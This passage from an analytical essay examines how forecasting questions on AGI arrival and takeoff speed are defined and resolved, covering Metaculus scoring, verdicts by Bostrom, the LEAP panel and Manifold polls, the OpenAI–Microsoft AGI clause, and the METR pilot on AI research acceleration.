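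Metaculus knows about the general problem. In an essay on its scoring system, it explains that it ranks long-range questions separately from short ones, and raises the possibility of ranking people by the forecasts they held when a question was a tenth of the way through its life. That would reward early judgement on most questions, but on this one the one-tenth point doesn't come until late 2034.

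None of this gives forecasters a reason to lie, because the scoring rule is "proper", meaning that a forecaster maximises her expected score by entering what she really believes, even when the score is tiny. But she lacks a reason to read the criteria on a separate page, think about who might run the Atari test, and come back every few months to update her forecast. A forecaster who expects superintelligence to be a catastrophe may not expect to collect any points.

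The 357 people who answered in mid-2026 presumably did so out of interest, or because journalists and researchers quote the median. Those motives may be enough to make people think carefully about whether superintelligence is coming, but they are less likely to make anyone careful about the difference between weak AGI as Anthony defined it and AGI in the usual sense. The median forecast is 28 months, and someone who misunderstands which event starts the clock could easily misdate the start by longer than that.

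## Letting a judge, a panel or a poll decide that AGI has arrived

Tests like the ones on Metaculus can go out of date, or go years without anyone running them. Some question writers instead start timing the takeoff when a named person, an expert panel or the majority in a poll declares that AGI exists.

A declaration is easy to check, so "When will Nick Bostrom say that AGI has arrived?" passes the clairvoyance test, while "When will AGI arrive?" fails it. But forecasters then have to predict what the judge will say as well as how the technology will develop. A judge may be wrong, be slow to decide or have a stake in the outcome, and any of these can shift the date that the question treats as the start of takeoff.

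### Waiting for Nick Bostrom

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting catastrophes and trying to persuade one another. One question was about the chance that Bostrom, who had polled AI experts with Müller a decade earlier, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. The institute and Rose Hadshar report the medians in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*:

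| | Answers | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Few experts answered, and "all experts" includes specialists in nuclear war and engineered diseases. The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so they are now poor evidence about AI. They are still useful for comparing how the same people forecast a judge's verdict and whether a definition would be met.

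In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants about AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The median superforecaster gave it 13%. On the Bostrom question, the superforecasters who also took this survey had a median of 21% by 2050 and 74.9% by 2100, and linear interpolation gives about 43% by 2070. Some of the gap may arise because only about 30 of the 78 superforecasters in the later survey had answered the Bostrom question, and because the later survey offered no incentives. But the obvious explanation is that forecasters expected Bostrom to be satisfied with much less than the replacement of all human labour. If so, a takeoff counted from his statement could start decades before one counted from the survey's definition.

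The tournament also had a test-based question, with a two-hour adversarial Turing test, two sets of questions and problems, and Montezuma's Revenge again. The superforecasters' median date for a system that passed was 2060. By the same straight-line method, their probability that Bostrom would have affirmed AGI reaches 50% in about 2077. They may have thought he would be harder to satisfy than the tests. However, the institute asked for dates on the test question and probabilities on the Bostrom question. In AI Impacts' surveys, people who gave dates expected human-level AI sooner than people who gave probabilities, so the format could account for part of the 17-year difference.

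Bostrom can be wrong about AGI, and he has no duty to announce his view promptly. One team in the tournament listed "Nick Bostrom Convincing" among the factors that might make the event highly unlikely, alongside existential catastrophes and slow scientific progress. Bostrom also has a reputation at stake as the author of *Superintelligence*, which might make him either quick to recognise what he had written about or reluctant to call a system AGI if it is much tamer than the ones in his book.

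He was born in 1973 and would be 127 in 2100, so if the affirmation came late in the century, he would have to live to an extraordinary age or somebody would have to stand in for him.

### More than half of a panel

A panel can replace its members. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Institute asked them for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. It then asked in which year this would happen, if it happens.

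According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI here means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks of the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

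This definition is looser than AI Impacts' definition of HLMI because it leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person, but stricter because matching an average professional isn't enough. A footnote to the same article gives a different definition, under which the system must beat the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. AI could take some years to go from matching a 90th-percentile lawyer to beating the best lawyer alive, so it matters which definition the panelists have in mind when they vote.

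The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100. If it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Asking in two steps avoids a problem common in the older surveys. A panelist might see a 50% chance that the panel will ever agree that AGI exists, but expect agreement around 2035 if it comes. If she has to give the year by which the chance reaches 50%, the strictly correct answer is around 2100, which hides her belief that AGI is either close or not coming. Answering 2035 would hide her doubt that the panel will ever agree. In the two-step form she can report both beliefs by writing 50% and then 2035.

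The two answers can also be multiplied to recover an unconditional forecast:

| | If the panel ever agrees | Unconditionally |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |

On these figures, the chance of agreement reaches 50% in about 2057, though this estimate is rough because it combines group medians. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" is therefore about seven years too early as an unconditional forecast. The remaining 20% includes the possibility that AGI never arrives, but also that it arrives after 2100, that most panelists refuse to recognise it, or that the institute stops running the panel this century.

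A majority of panelists is less likely than one philosopher to hold an eccentric view, but it can still be wrong. Nobody is going to measure an AI against 90th-percentile professionals in every office job, so the panelists will have to judge by impression whether it meets a numerical definition. They also can't give a verdict until the institute asks for one. If the vote is yearly, the verdict could come almost a year after most of them had made up their minds.

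The date also depends on who the median panelist is. If the institute recruits more sceptics in the 2030s, AGI will officially arrive later, even if AI develops the same way.

Panelists have a small interest in the outcome because they are forecasting a vote they will take part in. A panelist who predicted 2035 will look better if the panel votes yes in 2035. One vote in a large panel seldom decides the result, so this interest probably matters less than stubbornness or the wish not to look gullible.

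### A share of votes and a probability

In late 2025 the institute had a dispute about another of its panel questions. It had given panelists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would then say each one best matched reality. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. The institute's report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

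Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a forecast vote share isn't a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure the candidate will win. Two panelists who both predict that 30% of their colleagues will choose "slow" should write the same number, even if one is barely confident and the other is nearly certain.

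The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2025), in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, worked through what a careful respondent ought to write. Suppose she thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. If it happens, she expects about 85% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects about 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. The institute scores answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average of the two shares, weighted by how likely each is:

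0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%

Her real probability is 23%, but it would have been reported as 35%. If the institute had scored by absolute error instead, her best answer would have been 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case. Her answer depends on a scoring rule that few people would think about while filling in a survey. The question was three and a half pages long, and most of that described the scenarios.

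Another of Bouchard's examples is less damaging to the institute than it looks. In the example, someone is asked in 2026 what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. Bouchard argues that a person who thinks an eruption 51% likely should answer 100%, because the experts will all agree on what happened. But if her forecast is scored by squared error, she should answer 51%, the probability-weighted average of the two possible results, 100% and 0%. When a panel is sure to be unanimous and correct, the expected vote share equals the probability of the event. A panel judging AI progress can't be (relied on) to meet that condition. One of the report's authors mentioned that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened, while Bouchard put its chance of happening by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand.

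That author defended the wording as "intersubjective resolution", which means scoring people against what their peers later say. The institute wants to find out who forecasts well, but people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true, so a direct question about progress could never be scored. Ezra Karger of the institute added that forecasting what the panel will say is useful in itself, because someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still make an informative prediction of what everyone else will say.

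These are good reasons to ask about the panel, but not to report the answer as a probability of rapid progress. As titotal points out, one number can't separate a forecaster's view of AI from her view of the panel. She might write 50% because she thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, or because she thinks the panelists will vote at random.

David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted that he had misread the question. Titotal suggests asking respondents first for the probability of each scenario, then for the chance that the panel will choose it most often, and perhaps for the share of the panel they think would agree with them. Only the later questions can be scored, but the first would show what respondents believe about AI.

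By 2 December 2025 the institute had revised its report to say that the average expert predicts 23% of LEAP panelists will pick the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the point was useful but didn't affect the results much, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. That is fair to the report as a whole, and titotal agreed that one question out of 18 didn't discredit the others. But rewording the report can't show which question each respondent thought they were answering.

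The AGI question of 2026 avoids the problem with vote shares, because more than half the panel will either agree or not, and forecasters can give that event an ordinary probability. But it is the probability that the panel says AGI has arrived, which can differ from the probability that it has. Someone who gives AGI an 85% chance by 2100, and expects the panel to recognise it 92% of the time if it arrives and wrongly declare it 12% of the time if it doesn't, should answer 80%. So should someone who gives AGI a 75% chance and expects those two rates to be 95% and 35%. The institute nevertheless reports in a heading that most experts expect AGI before 2100, without mentioning the panel. The difference is probably small over so long a period, because a panel would have decades to correct its mistakes. It matters more for forecasts of the year AGI arrives, because a panel that will certainly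 recognise AGI eventually can still recognise it late.

### Two polls and a stopwatch

Bostrom's verdict and the LEAP vote have no end milestone, so by themselves they only date the start of a takeoff. A user of Manifold, a prediction market where people mostly bet play money, used verdicts to mark both the start and the end.

Manifold users vote in a monthly poll on whether weak AGI exists. The creator deliberately left AGI undefined, saying only that a weak system need not be able to manipulate the physical world. A nearly identical monthly poll on superintelligence, also undefined, was to begin in September 2024. The market resolves to "yes" if the superintelligence poll gets more yes votes than no votes no more than six months after the AGI poll first does, and to "no" if that takes seven months or more.

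A slow verdict at the start shortens the measured takeoff, just as a late test does on Metaculus, but here a slow verdict at the end can also lengthen it:

measured length = true length − delay at the start + delay at the end

Suppose AGI arrives in January 2030 and superintelligence in January 2031, so the true takeoff lasts 12 months. If voters take eight months to accept AGI and one month to accept superintelligence, the poll results change in September 2030 and February 2031. The measured takeoff is then five months, and the market pays out on a fast takeoff. If the delays were swapped, the results would change in February 2030 and September 2031, and the measured takeoff would be 19 months. Equal delays would cancel out, but there is little reason to expect them. People have argued about AGI for years, while a superintelligence might be obvious within weeks. If so, verdicts will tend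 to make takeoffs look faster than they were.

The polls can also produce a yes majority too early, by chance. Suppose that 45% of users believe AGI has arrived, that this share stays constant, and that a new random sample of 100 users votes each month. The chance of a yes majority is about 13% in any one month, and the chance of at least one within six months is better than even. Since the clock starts at the first majority, one such month is enough to start it, even if the next poll goes back to "no". The superintelligence poll has the same flaw. Requiring a majority for three months running would remove most of this risk, but the clock would start slightly later.

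The market's creator argues that a community consensus is more scientific than criteria chosen by one person. A poll avoids the problems with using SAT exams and Atari games as criteria, and it keeps up with what people mean by "AGI". But that meaning can change while the poll is running. When the market opened, a third of respondents thought weak AGI existed, and the trend pointed to a majority in February 2025. If people raise their standards as they get used to capable AI, the poll could stay below half for years while AI improves a great deal, then pass half shortly before superintelligence arrives.

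The market's rules don't stop traders from voting in the polls, so voters may have money or play money at stake. Someone who has bet on a fast takeoff would want a majority to declare AGI late and superintelligence early, and someone who has bet against it would want the opposite. If a majority declares superintelligence before a majority has declared AGI, the market resolves to "yes". As on Metaculus, a contradictory order of events would be recorded as an extremely fast takeoff.

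Another Manifold market, *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?*, relies on a poll that a user repeats at the start of each year about the year just ended. The creator was on hiatus when the poll for 2024 was due, and another user offered to post one. A yearly poll can make the verdict very late, and forgetting to run it can delay the verdict further.

Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* relies on a general consensus that some AI is AGI, but counts six months from the creation of that AI. This is a better design because late recognition doesn't make the takeoff look shorter. If people agree in 2032 that a system built in 2030 was AGI, the six months start in 2030. Any judge or panel could do the same by also naming the date on which AGI arrived. They might disagree about the date, though, and the takeoff might be over before anyone could measure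 it.

### The OpenAI and Microsoft clause

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and got commercial rights to its technology, but only up to AGI, so for several years billions of dollars could depend on whether AGI had arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the changes in that clause. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is too vague to settle a dispute over that much money. Willison quotes a December 2024 press report that the companies had agreed in 2023 that AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

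That definition has the advantage of being numerical, but it has little to do with takeoff. A company might earn $100 billion from a good chatbot with a billion customers, or it might develop superintelligence before selling much.

In October 2025 the companies brought in a panel. OpenAI (2025), in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, announced that once OpenAI declared AGI, independent experts would have to verify the declaration. By then Microsoft held a stake of about 27%, worth around $135 billion, as Fortune (2025) also reported. Several things depended on the verdict:

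- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last "until Artificial General Intelligence".
- If Microsoft used that technology to build AGI of its own, limits on computing power would apply until AGI was declared.

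Microsoft's rights to models and products ran through 2032 whatever the panel decided, and included models developed after AGI, so the panel's verdict mattered less. OpenAI's summary is also imprecise about when AGI begins. Some terms depended on the panel's verification, one on the declaration, and one simply on AGI, and these could have been three different dates.

An early verdict would have freed OpenAI from sharing revenue with Microsoft and from Microsoft's exclusive rights, while a late one would have let Microsoft keep collecting its share. Windows Central recalled earlier claims that OpenAI had been planning to declare AGI prematurely by releasing a coding agent. A panel is a sensible protection against that, but it could only verify a declaration that OpenAI had already made. If OpenAI had built AGI and chosen not to declare it, to avoid attention from regulators, the panel could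 not have intervened.

Outsiders could not have predicted with much confidence whether or when the panel would verify AGI, because they would have had to guess who was on it and what OpenAI and Microsoft had told its members to look for. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin of billion-dollar deals* reports that the companies published no definition, no criteria and no list of members. It adds that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to award itself an AGI milestone.

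The arrangement did not last long. On 27 February 2026, *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later the companies amended the agreement. Under the new terms, described in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence for models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

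Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder reported the same. The revenue share has a fixed end date, and there are no exclusive rights left for AGI to end. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, so the rule on confidential research methods could in principle have survived. A takeoff question written in October 2025 could have started its clock at the panel's verification, but six months later the two companies had lost most of their reasons to ask the panel anything.

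## The METR and Forecasting Research Institute pilot on faster AI progress

A question writer can ask respondents to assume a particular test result and forecast what will follow, rather than wait for a judge to declare that AGI exists. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot study with 18 participants, reported in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). Participants estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast, first without any assumptions and then assuming that AI had reached various levels of research ability.

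The pilot's results can show how much an assumption changed people's answers, unlike those of Müller and Bostrom and AI Impacts, who asked about takeoff only under an assumption.

### The participants and the target

Eight of the participants were experts on forecasting AI, and the other ten were superforecasters. Of the experts, one had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in an AI-related field, and three others had done research in machine learning. METR warns that these eight don't represent AI experts in general. In groups this small, one person's change of mind can move the median, and on several questions the participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

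Participants estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" would grow by at least the same factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

Effective compute combines computing power and better algorithms in one number. Suppose a team had to match the performance of a 2023 model using the algorithms of 2020, with about three months to adapt them and unlimited computing power. The growth in effective compute between a weaker 2020 model and the 2023 model is the factor by which the team would have to multiply the 2020 model's computing power. If the 2023 model used twice as much computing power, and its algorithms could also have matched the 2020 model's performance with half the computing power, effective compute grew by a factor of 2 × 2 = 4.

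The "threefold" acceleration applies to the growth rate, so the target is more demanding than it may sound. If effective compute grew by a factor of g each year from 2018 to 2024, it grew by g^6 over the six years. To grow that much in two years, it would have to grow by g^3 a year. If g were 10, a number chosen only for illustration, effective compute would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years instead of tenfold a year for six.

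Both groups thought that growth in physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate much, and that the most likely source of acceleration was post-training, the work developers do on a model after its initial training. If the tenfold yearly growth came from a fourfold increase in computing power and a 2.5-fold improvement in algorithms, and computing power kept growing at that rate, algorithms would have to improve 250-fold a year for overall growth to reach a thousandfold. Since 2.5^6 is about 244, that would mean about six years of algorithmic progress at the earlier rate, every year.

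The deadline is also strict. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to start by the beginning of January 2027, but METR describes the assumptions as AI matching top human researchers "by 2027". If AI reached that level at the end of 2027 and progress immediately tripled, the last eligible period would contain one year at the old pace and one at three times that pace. The total would be four ordinary years of progress, two short of the target. A respondent who was certain that AI researchers would triple the pace of progress could therefore still answer 0%.

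### Why they measured growth instead of AGI

METR wanted to know what a high score on a research test would imply. It reasoned that a tripling of the pace of AI progress would be a sign that AI was transforming research, because developers may already be unable to sustain the investment that the current pace requires. Forecasters can also compare a growth rate with those of earlier years, and they don't have to decide which system counts as AGI.

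Someone still has to decide when two models perform equally well. Earlier researchers mostly used perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but it misses improvements from post-training, including those behind reasoning models. METR therefore had participants imagine a panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other evidence to compare the models' economic value. This reintroduces some of the problems with panels, although experts can probably agree more easily on a rough ratio than on whether AGI exists.

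Nobody can observe the answer until well after the fact, either. In a later note, METR (2026) calls acceleration in AI capabilities a lagging measure, because it is visible only once a finished model has the capabilities. Participants were also comparing future progress with the pace of 2018–2024, so any speedup since then counts towards the target. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, an April 2026 report by the research group Epoch AI, found strong evidence of faster progress in three of the four measures it examined, apparently starting with the reasoning models of 2024.

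### Forecasts with and without an assumption

These are the medians, as far as METR gives figures for them:

| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human scores on day-long research tasks | Little change | Little change |
| AI beats human researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some much more sceptical |

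The month-long projects more than doubled the superforecasters' median and moved the experts' by half a percentage point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an overview of research for policymakers, obscures this difference with the phrase "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%", since the experts' median was already above 18% before the projects.

METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete with people on month-long projects would resolve most of the two groups' disagreement about acceleration. The gap does shrink from 12 points to 2.5, but only if AI succeeds. Write C for success on the projects and B for threefold acceleration. A consistent person's answers have to satisfy

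P(B) = P(C) × P(B | C) + P(not C) × P(B | not C)

If both groups gave C a 30% chance (an invented figure), failure would leave the experts at 19.8% and the superforecasters at 3.7%. The gap would then be 16 points, wider than at the start. The calculation treats each median as one person's opinion, but for any set of consistent forecasters who agree on the chance of success, if one result would bring them closer together, the other must move them further apart.

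The third assumption, agreement among a panel, affected the experts' forecasts by far the most. Such agreement may partly result from acceleration, since a panel would more easily agree that AI can replace researchers if progress had already accelerated. A high probability of acceleration given such an assumption therefore doesn't show that respondents expect automated research to cause it.

### Assumptions that people already expect

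The day-long tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended problems in machine learning engineering. According to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), each should take a human expert about eight hours. METR explains that the assumption of a superhuman score gave participants little new information because many of them already expected one by 2027.

The equation above shows why: neither term on the right can be negative, so P(B | C) can't be more than P(B) / P(C). Someone who gives acceleration a 20% chance and is 95% sure of the RE-Bench score can raise her forecast to about 21% at most when she assumes that score. If she thought the score only 25% likely, assuming it could raise her forecast to as much as 80%. By the same rule, an expert whose forecast rose from 20% to more than 50% when assuming the panel agreed must have thought that agreement less than 40% likely.

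The participants' written reasons suggest that METR's explanation is incomplete, because some of them didn't think the RE-Bench score meant much. One participant called superhuman coding "essentially the baseline scenario", which fits METR's explanation. But another gave the score only an "at least 50%" chance, so reaching it could still have changed their forecast a lot. This person expected developers to train their models for the test, deliberately or not, which would make a high score weak evidence of broader skill. A third doubted that RE-Bench captures novelty and open-ended planning, which matter more for speeding up research.

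Forecasters outside the pilot also expected a high score. The median forecast from 13 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025) was March 2027. That question's threshold is slightly higher than the pilot's 1.4.

An assumption that seems surprising can become ordinary quickly, because forecasters often underestimate progress on benchmarks. In late 2025, the median expert on the institute's LEAP panel predicted that the best AI would reach 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. As Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports, GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. (That was 5 problems out of 15, so the percentage is rough.)

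AI has probably passed the pilot's day-long milestone and may be close to the month-long one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites Anthropic's result that Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at a time horizon of 40 hours, about a working week. *TasteVal* (2026), a comparison of how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments, finds that since GPT-5.2, a model's progress per unit of experimental computing power has doubled with every 4.6-point rise on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Neither test involved a month-long project. If AI does succeed at one, the superforecasters' 2025 answers imply that they should more than double their forecasts, unless they think the success came too late for six years' worth of progress to fit into two years before 2029.

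*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also sets the pilot's 8–20% beside a May 2026 prediction by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. Clark was forecasting an ability, which is closer to one of the pilot's assumptions than to the outcome it forecast, so the difference between the figures should not be read as a jump in expected acceleration. Someone could agree with him and still doubt that progress would triple within the pilot's time frame.

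### Reading AGI into a growth rate

In another part of the pilot, participants estimated the chance of four extreme events, including global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. With no assumption about acceleration, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for all four events, and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave considerably higher estimates when they assumed the threefold acceleration, or even a tenfold one, but the gap between them didn't close. The relative increases were similar, so the superforecasters' estimates, which started near zero, rose little in absolute terms. Tripling, for example, would raise an estimate of 0.4% to 1.2% and one of 18% to 54%.

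The two groups' written reasons show that they imagined different scenarios. Experts generally took threefold acceleration to imply AGI, and expected AGI to change energy use enormously. Superforecasters were split on whether it implied AGI. They also doubted that AGI would have such a large effect, because they expected physical and technical barriers and human intervention to limit it.

METR defined the acceleration without mentioning AGI, but the experts still considered AGI when they answered. They read the question correctly, because supposing that something has happened also means supposing whatever probably caused it or came with it. Someone who thinks that only AGI could triple the pace of progress should therefore imagine a world with AGI. Replacing "AGI" with a number makes a question easier to settle, but respondents can still disagree about AGI when they work out what the number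 implies.

The answers can be split into the two steps. Let E be one of the extreme events and assume acceleration throughout:

P(E) = P(AGI) × P(E | AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(E | no AGI)

A hypothetical expert is 90% sure that the acceleration involves AGI, and gives E a 50% chance with AGI and 5% without it, so her answer is 45.5%. A hypothetical superforecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the acceleration involves AGI, and gives E a 2% chance with AGI and 0.2% without it, so his answer is 1.1%. If she persuaded him to adopt her 90%, his answer would rise only to 1.8%, because most of their disagreement is about what AGI would do. The pilot's medians can't show whether real participants differ in the same proportions. Asking participants for the probability of AGI given the acceleration would have made that clear, but it would have required a definition of AGI.

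### Confusing "B if A" with "A and B"

People can understand an assumption and still calculate the wrong probability from it. In *Conditionals and conditional probability*, Evans, Handley and Over (2003) ran three experiments in which participants learned how often each combination of two features occurred, then judged the probability of a sentence of the form "if p then q". Half gave the conditional probability, P(q | p), and most of the others gave P(p and q), the probability that both are true.

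*Understanding Conditionals in the East* (Nakamura, Shao and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with seven chips: three black squares, one white square, two black circles and one white circle. How likely is it that if a randomly chosen chip is square, it is black? Three of the four squares are black, so the conditional probability is 3/4. Three of the seven chips are black squares, so the probability of "square and black" is 3/7. Nakamura and colleagues compared Chinese and Japanese students with French participants from an earlier study. Some people judged the "if" sentence, and others judged the chance of winning a bet on it.

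| | French | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence: answered 3/4 | 69% | 51% | 62% |
| Sentence: answered 3/7 | 14% | 22% | 24% |
| Bet: answered 3/4 | 61% | 37% | 36% |
| Bet: answered 3/7 | 18% | 34% | 48% |

Over and Evans (2003), in *The Probability of Conditionals*, explain the usual answer by the Ramsey test, in which a person first supposes that p is true and then judges how likely q is on that supposition. Some people may answer 3/7 because counting black squares among all the chips takes fewer mental steps than setting the circles aside first. But many of the Chinese and Japanese students who gave that answer had understood the supposition and worked out 3/4, then multiplied it by the 4/7 chance of drawing a square, which brought their doubt about the supposition back into the answer.

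A sceptic who did the same with a takeoff question would seem to expect a very slow takeoff. Suppose he gives HLMI a 50% chance of ever arriving and agrees with the 2023 AI Impacts medians, which give a 10% chance of superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI and a 60% chance within 30. If he multiplies both figures by 50%, he will answer 5% and 30%. The median takeoff is 19 years on a log-normal curve through the original figures, but more than a century on one through the reduced figures.

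Probably few AI researchers answer this way. Nakamura and colleagues report that the "and" answers disappear when psychologists use everyday sentences, such as "If global warming continues, then Hamburg will be flooded", and become rarer as people practise on the artificial ones. *The probability of causal conditionals* (Over, Hadjichristidis and colleagues, 2007) found that P(q | p) predicted people's judgments of sentences about cause and effect far better than anything else did. In *Understanding causal conditionals*, Evans, Handley and colleagues gave everyday causal sentences to 160 students and found no sign of a group that read "if" as "and". A takeoff question is more like those sentences than like a question about chips. AI Impacts also told respondents outright to assume HLMI, so they didn't have to work out what an "if" meant.

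Human-level AI is less familiar than floods, though, and people who reject the assumption that it has arrived have a reason to multiply their answer by the assumption's probability. Someone judging a sentence about the weather has no such reason. At least one of Müller and Bostrom's respondents, Mark Bishop, answered zero on these grounds. Even so, a minority could distort a group's result only to a limited extent. If 15% of respondents halved their answers but were otherwise like everyone else, a mean of 60% would fall to 55.5%.

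The pilot also allows a check, missing from the larger surveys, on whether participants read "if" as "and". A and B together can't be more probable than B alone, so anyone who reads the question that way will give the same answer or a lower one once an assumption is added. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, and the experts' rose from 20% to more than 50% when they assumed the panel's agreement, so most participants can't have read it that way. AI Impacts could run the same check by asking some respondents how likely superintelligence is by a given year, then asking them again on the assumption that HLMI arrives before then.

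### Choosing the assumption with conditional trees

METR chose its assumptions from the kinds of test it could imagine running. The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier tried to find useful assumptions systematically. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and then which earlier events, among those the person considered at least 10% likely, would change that estimate most. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with a branch for each outcome and a new probability of extinction at the end of every branch.

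The interviews led to 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters answered all of them quickly, then answered a smaller set at greater length. Eleven experts also answered part of the smaller set. McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that knowing the answer would remove on average. A question scores well only if the event is reasonably likely and would change the person's forecast of extinction. If the month-long projects in METR's pilot are again given an invented 30% chance of success, knowing their outcome would remove about 9% of a superforecaster's uncertainty about threefold acceleration, by the same measure, and practically none of an expert's.

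Asking whether AI will match human intelligence, as most takeoff questions do in some form, was nearly useless for the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk. For comparison, McCaslin and colleagues included a popular Metaculus question on whether human-machine intelligence parity would arrive before 2040. The superforecasters put the chance at 53%, so they considered the outcome uncertain, unlike that of the RE-Bench question. Assuming parity by 2040 left their average estimate of extinction risk unchanged, and the question removed 0.14% of their uncertainty about that risk. The four experts who answered raised their risk estimates by a factor of 1.4 on average, and the question removed about 4% of their uncertainty. A milestone that everybody recognises as important can still be of little help in finding out why people disagree, though parity might well matter more to a forecast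 of takeoff speed than to one of extinction.

The groups also moved their estimates of extinction risk in opposite directions on the assumption that no aligned AGI (one that is both very capable and does what people intend) exists by 2070. The experts' estimate goes up by half, while the superforecasters' goes down by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all. The experts presumably pictured an AGI that nobody had managed to align. Both situations satisfy the assumption, just as a threefold acceleration could happen with or without AGI.

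On average, the interview questions that would be settled by 2030 were nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular questions from forecasting websites. That average depends on eight people, and sometimes on just one of them. The top-rated question for 2030 was about AI systems stopping large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money. It ranked first because one superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise his estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, so cases where the event happened made up half of his total estimate of extinction risk. The survey software checked that this product was no larger than the person's overall estimate. It would not have caught anyone who mistakenly gave the chance of both the event and extinction, rather than the chance of extinction if the event happened,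 because that mistake makes the product smaller.

The method could work for takeoff if researchers were asked which events of the next few years would most change their forecasts of, say, superintelligence before 2040, rather than extinction. The method takes a lot of work, and the experts were more willing to be interviewed than to rate the questions afterwards.

McCaslin and colleagues propose returning to their forecasters when the questions start to resolve in 2030, to check whether people change their minds as much as they said they would. METR and the institute may be able to check this sooner, because their 18 participants have said how they would respond to superhuman scores on day-long research tasks.

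## AI 2027 and a starting event that stays inside a company

METR's pilot asked what would follow from test results, which researchers can publish, but the best-known forecast of AI takeoff starts from an event that a company could keep secret. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, might build superintelligence by the end of 2027. Their group, the AI Futures Project, published numerical forecasts to support the story. Its *Timelines Forecast* predicts when the leading company will "internally develop" a superhuman coder, and its takeoff forecast starts from the same event.

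### Four milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, divide the takeoff into three stages between four milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up of AI software research | Time to next milestone, people only | Median time to next milestone, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
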